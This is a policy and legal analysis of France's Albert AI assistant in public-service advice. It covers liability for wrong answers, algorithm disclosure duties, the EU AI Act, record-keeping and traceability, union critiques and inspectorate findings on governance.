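Measuring what share of errors advisers catch requires a separate experiment, because a test of the tool alone doesn't involve them. DINUM could give advisers practice cases in which specialists have planted known errors among correct answers, allow them the time they would have at a real counter, and count the errors they correct. If they corrected 40 of 50 planted errors, the measured rate would be 80%, and the true rate would plausibly be between about 67% and 89%. Advisers who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so the result would be closer to an upper limit than to their everyday rate.

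## Who is responsible when an answer is wrong

Advisers will miss some wrong answers, and a citizen may lose money as a result. In French law, the body that gave the advice is normally responsible for it, whether or not it used AI. Proving a claim is harder, because the citizen has to show what the adviser told her, and there may be no record of how the tool reached its answer.

### A lost grant

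Suppose the invented winter heating grant is worth €200 and the building manager must request it by 31 March. In February the adviser, relying on Albert, tells the tenant that she can apply online herself. The authority refuses her application in April, too late for the manager to file.

She can't demand the grant itself, since wrong information does not entitle her to a benefit if she doesn't meet its conditions. But she can claim compensation, because French administrative courts have long treated precise but wrong information as a fault by the service that gave it. She would have to prove the fault and that it caused her a loss. She would not have to show that anybody used the AI carelessly, because the wrong advice is itself the fault.

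The link is open to argument, since the manager might have missed the deadline anyway. Courts often treat such a loss as the loss of a chance:

compensation = value of the benefit × probability of receiving it with correct advice

If there was an 80% chance that the manager would have filed in time, she gets €160. She would get less, or nothing, if she had withheld a fact that decided the case.

She must first write to the body she holds responsible, and can go to court if it refuses or does not reply within two months. Few people would sue over €160, so a more realistic route is the Défenseur des droits, the national ombudsman, who takes up disputes with public services free of charge but cannot order compensation.

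Her claim is against whoever runs the office. If a town council runs it, the case goes to an administrative court, and if an association does, the case may belong in a civil court. The authority that refused her application applied the rule correctly, so she has no claim over the refusal itself.

The citizen would not normally sue the adviser. French law distinguishes a fault of the service, for which the public employer pays, from a personal fault, such as malice or exceptionally serious misconduct. Trusting an approved tool in good faith would almost certainly be a fault of the service. Under DINUM's guide, staff remain responsible for their decisions, but this professional duty does not make them personally liable to the citizen.

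### What the administration must disclose

The code governing relations between the public and the administration requires a notice on any individual decision based on an algorithm (article L. 311-3-1). If the person asks, the administration must also explain how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and their sources, which parameters it applied to the case and their weights, and what operations it carried out. Administrations with at least 50 staff must publish the rules of the main algorithms they use in individual decisions.

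Human review does not remove these duties. The rule requires an explanation of "how far" the algorithm contributed, which would make little sense if it covered only fully automated decisions. Fully automated decisions face stricter conditions under the data protection act of 1978. They are void without the notice, and the administration must understand the system well enough to explain it in detail. A human signature may not exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it.

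All of this applies to decisions, though, not to advice given at a counter. The April refusal was a decision, but the authority did not use Albert to make it. So the tenant has no right under this article to learn that Albert had any part in her loss.

The legal position changes if the authority uses a tool built on Albert API to prepare its refusal. If the tool only improves the wording, the duty probably does not apply. If the tool summarises her file and an official decides from the summary, it has contributed to the decision, so the duty plausibly applies. In either case, the authority must give its legal and factual reasons for the refusal. Explaining the model's "parameters" would be difficult, because a language model has billions of them and none corresponds to a rule about heating. It would be more useful for the administration to disclose the model's name and the documents and instructions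 it gave the model.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Cunéo and colleagues note that these include many systems administrations are likely to use, such as those for access to social benefits. The category covers tools meant to help public authorities evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

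The France services version of Albert may or may not have counted as high-risk under the EU AI Act. DINUM presented it as a way to find information, and the Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work. But many of the questions advisers would have asked it were about eligibility.

For a high-risk system, the provider must document the design, test its accuracy, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight, including awareness of automation bias. The body that uses the system must assign trained people to supervise it, and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Cunéo and colleagues write that oversight sometimes requires at least two officials, but the Act applies that rule to remote biometric identification, not benefits.

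The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties and gave existing systems intended for public authorities until August 2030. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the start to as late as December 2027 for this category. These duties may therefore not yet protect the tenant.

Other duties start earlier. Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have had to document them and give information to those who build on them. Under the 2024 text, from August 2026, people who interact directly with a chatbot must know that it is one, but the tenant spoke to a human adviser instead.

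The AI Act does not give her compensation. A new EU directive on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It applies to injury, property damage and loss of data, but not to a lost grant. She would still have to rely on the ordinary French law of fault.

### Who controls what

DINUM's director, Stéphanie Schaer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 14 April 2026 that DINUM is a service of the Prime Minister (Assemblée nationale, *Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques*, 2026). Neither DINUM nor a ministry has its own legal personality, so a citizen who blames either one has to sue the state. If a ministry's tool on DINUM's gateway gives bad advice, the citizen therefore doesn't need to work out which of the two made the mistake.

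This matters more when the user is a separate body. In February 2026, the government told the deputy Sandra Delannoy that 200 administrations were using Albert API, including CNAV, the national pension fund (*Mise en place d'outils d'intelligence artificielle pour la détection des fraudes*). If a CNAV tool misinformed a pensioner, CNAV would be responsible. To recover any compensation from the state, it would need to show that the gateway was at fault and not its own documents or instructions.

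Schaer told the inquiry that DINUM itself contracts with Mistral AI, the model supplier, and with Outscale, which provides computing power, for the state's shared generative AI base. The tenant has no contract with either company. The state could claim against them only for something they had promised, and a supplier is unlikely to promise that every answer will be true. Cunéo and colleagues propose standard contract clauses on suppliers' responsibilities, but mainly so that administrations can change supplier and keep control of their data.

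| Party | What it controls | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| DINUM | The gateway and the choice of models; for Albert France services, also the documents and instructions | Leaves an outdated page in the search index |
| Administration using the tool | Its own documents, instructions, tests and staff rules | Puts a tool into service without testing exceptions |
| Member of staff | The question, the check and what the citizen hears | Leaves out a fact that the citizen gave |
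| Model supplier | The model's training and documentation | Supplies a model that breaches the contract |

DINUM does not examine every tool on its gateway. Schaer said that ministries need its approval to start a digital project above €15 million, or to buy online software for more than €2 million a year. By comparison, Cunéo and colleagues put DINUM's total AI commitments for 2023 to 2025 at €8.7 million. Most tools on the gateway probably fall below these thresholds. The review also covers matters such as cost, security and how the project is run, and Schaer did not mention the accuracy of answers.

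### The records needed to trace an error

To find out where the tenant's answer went wrong, an investigator would need:

- the question as the adviser typed it, with the date and time;
- the passages that the system retrieved, in the version it used that day;
- the instructions to the model, its exact version and its settings;
- the answer on the screen, and what the adviser then told the tenant;
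- the official rule in force on that date.

Asking the same question again later is an unreliable way to recover the original answer, because the model, the page or the index may have changed, and the answer can vary even if they haven't.

These records may be stored in several places. The gateway handles the request, but the administration's own software may hold the instructions and the documents. Dufour and colleagues also describe an option for local authorities to host Albert on their own servers, in which case DINUM might hold nothing. No server records what the adviser said aloud. The simplest remedy is to give the citizen a printed copy of the answer with its date and source, which would also be her best evidence.

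How long the logs are kept also matters. A claim against the state or a local authority generally lapses four years after the end of the year in which the loss arose. The tenant, who lost her grant in April 2026, could therefore claim until the end of 2030, but logs kept for only the AI Act's minimum of six months would be deleted by the autumn of 2026. Under data protection law, however, administrations should not keep personal details longer than they need them. One compromise would be to keep the technical record without her name and give her a reference number for it.

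### Traceability: Maurel's question

In May 2025, the deputy Emmanuel Maurel argued in *Risques de l'utilisation de l'IA dans les décisions administratives* that decisions made with AI are hard to explain if nobody can trace them. He was writing about generative AI in administration generally and did not name Albert. He linked the problem to the constitutional principle that citizens must be able to understand the law, and cited a national AI commission that had recommended explainability and human control for every use of generative AI in public services.

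The government replied in July 2025 that DINUM's projects followed principles of human control, traceable processing, bias checks and transparent decisions, and that DINUM was preparing common recommendations for the ministries. The reply did not specify which records to keep, for how long, or how a citizen could obtain them, and it did not mention liability or appeals.

Maurel's wording made this easier. After raising traceability, he ended by asking what the government would do about data security, confidentiality and sovereignty, and it answered that question in more detail. Neither Schaer nor the deputies discussed wrong answers from AI at her hearing, which was part of an inquiry into France's dependence on foreign technology.

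### Debate before deployment: the CGT

In April, the CGT (2026), one of France's largest union confederations, called for a compulsory impact study before any deployment of AI. The study would cover the environmental footprint, including water, energy, metals and land. The union also wanted staff representatives to help analyse the effects on work, jobs and health beforehand.

Its finance federation, CGT Finances, goes further. In *Les conséquences du développement du numérique et de l'IA sur nos missions*, it demands a moratorium on automation without prior debate, a social impact study for every AI project and independent audits of the finance ministry's tools. It also wants to ban all automated decisions and require a human to take each decision, give reasons for it and be able to explain it. French law allows some automated decisions under conditions. In *GT IA du 27 mai 2026* (2026),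 the federation also warns of a "dilution des responsabilités" (dilution of responsibility) and asks for staff to have the right to raise the alarm about abuses.

None of the three texts mentions Albert. Albert was never meant to make decisions, so a ban on automated decisions would not have stopped it. The requirement that a human be able to explain the result is more relevant, because an adviser can explain a rule after reading the whole page but can't explain why Albert left out an exception.

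The government's June 2025 reply to the deputy Karl Olive, *Développement de l'intelligence artificielle dans la fonction publique*, names Albert API. In it, the government promised that the deployment of AI would rely on social dialogue, and cited training and small trials with volunteers. Talks took place, but the CGT complained that it had received no preparatory document on the subject of the April meeting, and its finance federation complained that the papers for the May meeting had arrived only three working days ahead. The general opening of L'Assistant came less than three weeks after the May meeting. Cunéo and colleagues, who are state inspectors, partly support the unions. They describe such dialogue as still rare and consider it important for making AI tools work better.

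Other unions have been more welcoming. Dufour and colleagues met representatives of Alliance du Trèfle, the CFDT, FO and UNSA at the agriculture ministry and found them open to AI solutions in general. The inspectors recommended that each technical trial include a study of its effects on jobs and skills, similar to the CGT's social impact study. They also advised the ministry to write its rules on generative AI with staff.

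### Opacity and bias: Solidaires and Guillaud

Solidaires, a more radical union federation, objects that employers impose AI without involving the people who have to use it. Its *L'IA au travail une question syndicale* (2025) mentions errors and hallucinations, results that staff cannot explain, and extra work to correct the AI's mistakes. The union uses data protection impact assessments and requests to the commission on access to administrative documents to find out what administrations have deployed. An adviser's union could try the same methods to obtain test results for a tool that uses Albert API.

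*L'intelligence artificielle, vecteur de discriminations*, by the trade union Solidaires, takes its main evidence on bias from systems other than Albert. Its main example from the French public sector is the algorithm that the family benefit funds use to score claimants and decide whom to check. For instance, receiving a disability allowance raises the score, and a high income lowers it. The union cites the writer Hubert Guillaud, whose book *Les algorithmes contre la société* criticises the funds for not telling people that the score exists or how it is calculated. People who don't know about the score can hardly challenge it. About fifteen associations have taken the matter to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court.

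Albert does not score claimants, and neither the union's text nor the argument it takes from Guillaud is about Albert. Their point about recourse still applies, because the tenant can't challenge Albert's part in her advice if nobody tells her about it. Their point about bias needs adapting, because the people most at risk from a tool like Albert are those whose cases depend on exceptions. Without accuracy figures by type of case, neither DINUM nor its critics can show whether Albert failed these people more often.

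The government's answer to Maurel lists bias evaluation among DINUM's principles but gives no results. Its answer to Delannoy describes Albert API as secure and compliant with data protection law, which does not show that it is fair or accurate.

### The shadow AI argument

Defenders of a state tool point out that staff will use AI anyway. Cunéo and colleagues argue that administrations can phase out shadow AI quickly only if they offer their staff secure tools. Their estimate that up to 40% of public officials use shadow AI is an extrapolation, but Dufour and colleagues also found that some agriculture ministry staff had even bought personal licences.

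Responsibility is a strong argument for an official tool, which at least makes it possible to keep a record. If an adviser uses a private ChatGPT account and passes on a wrong answer, the employer is still liable to the citizen but can't retrieve the question, doesn't know which model replied and can't correct the fault for the next person.

The argument doesn't show that the official tool is accurate. Staff may also trust answers from a state-approved tool more, and so catch a smaller share of its errors. And the argument now mostly supports L'Assistant rather than Albert. Cunéo and colleagues note that the government announced Albert in 2024 as the future standard tool for all public staff, and conclude that this roll-out "has not materialised".

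### What the inspectorates found on governance

Cunéo and colleagues treat errors and bias as a known property of language models and ask who manages the risk. They do not measure how often Albert or any other French tool is wrong. They conclude that responsibility for a public decision cannot be delegated, and that administrations need a clear chain of responsibility covering development, integration and daily use, with records and a means of redress.

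Each ministry largely runs its own AI projects, and no steering body brings DINUM and DITP together. DINUM's incomplete inventory listed 141 AI products in 80 government units. Digital departments do most of the work, and senior managers do not explicitly decide which risks to accept. As a result, nobody with authority may have decided what error rate is tolerable for a tool that advises citizens.

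They found that administrations do far too little to assess the quality of the data behind their AI. They recommend adversarial testing before deployment, in which staff, experts and user representatives try to make the system fail. Such a test could usefully start with a few questions about collective heating contracts. They also recommend monitoring the system throughout its life after deployment.

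They support their warnings with examples of failures abroad. Spain took a system called MeQA offline within hours after it made repeated errors about medicines, and Australia's Robodebt sent out thousands of unfounded debt claims. They also write that the Dutch fraud detection system SyRI contributed to the government's resignation, but they seem to confuse two cases. A court stopped SyRI in 2020, and the government resigned in 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal. Most of these systems scored people or calculated debts, so they are a poor guide to how often an assistant like Albert gives wrong advice. The cases do show how long redress can take when an administration trusts a system's output and leaves citizens to prove it wrong.
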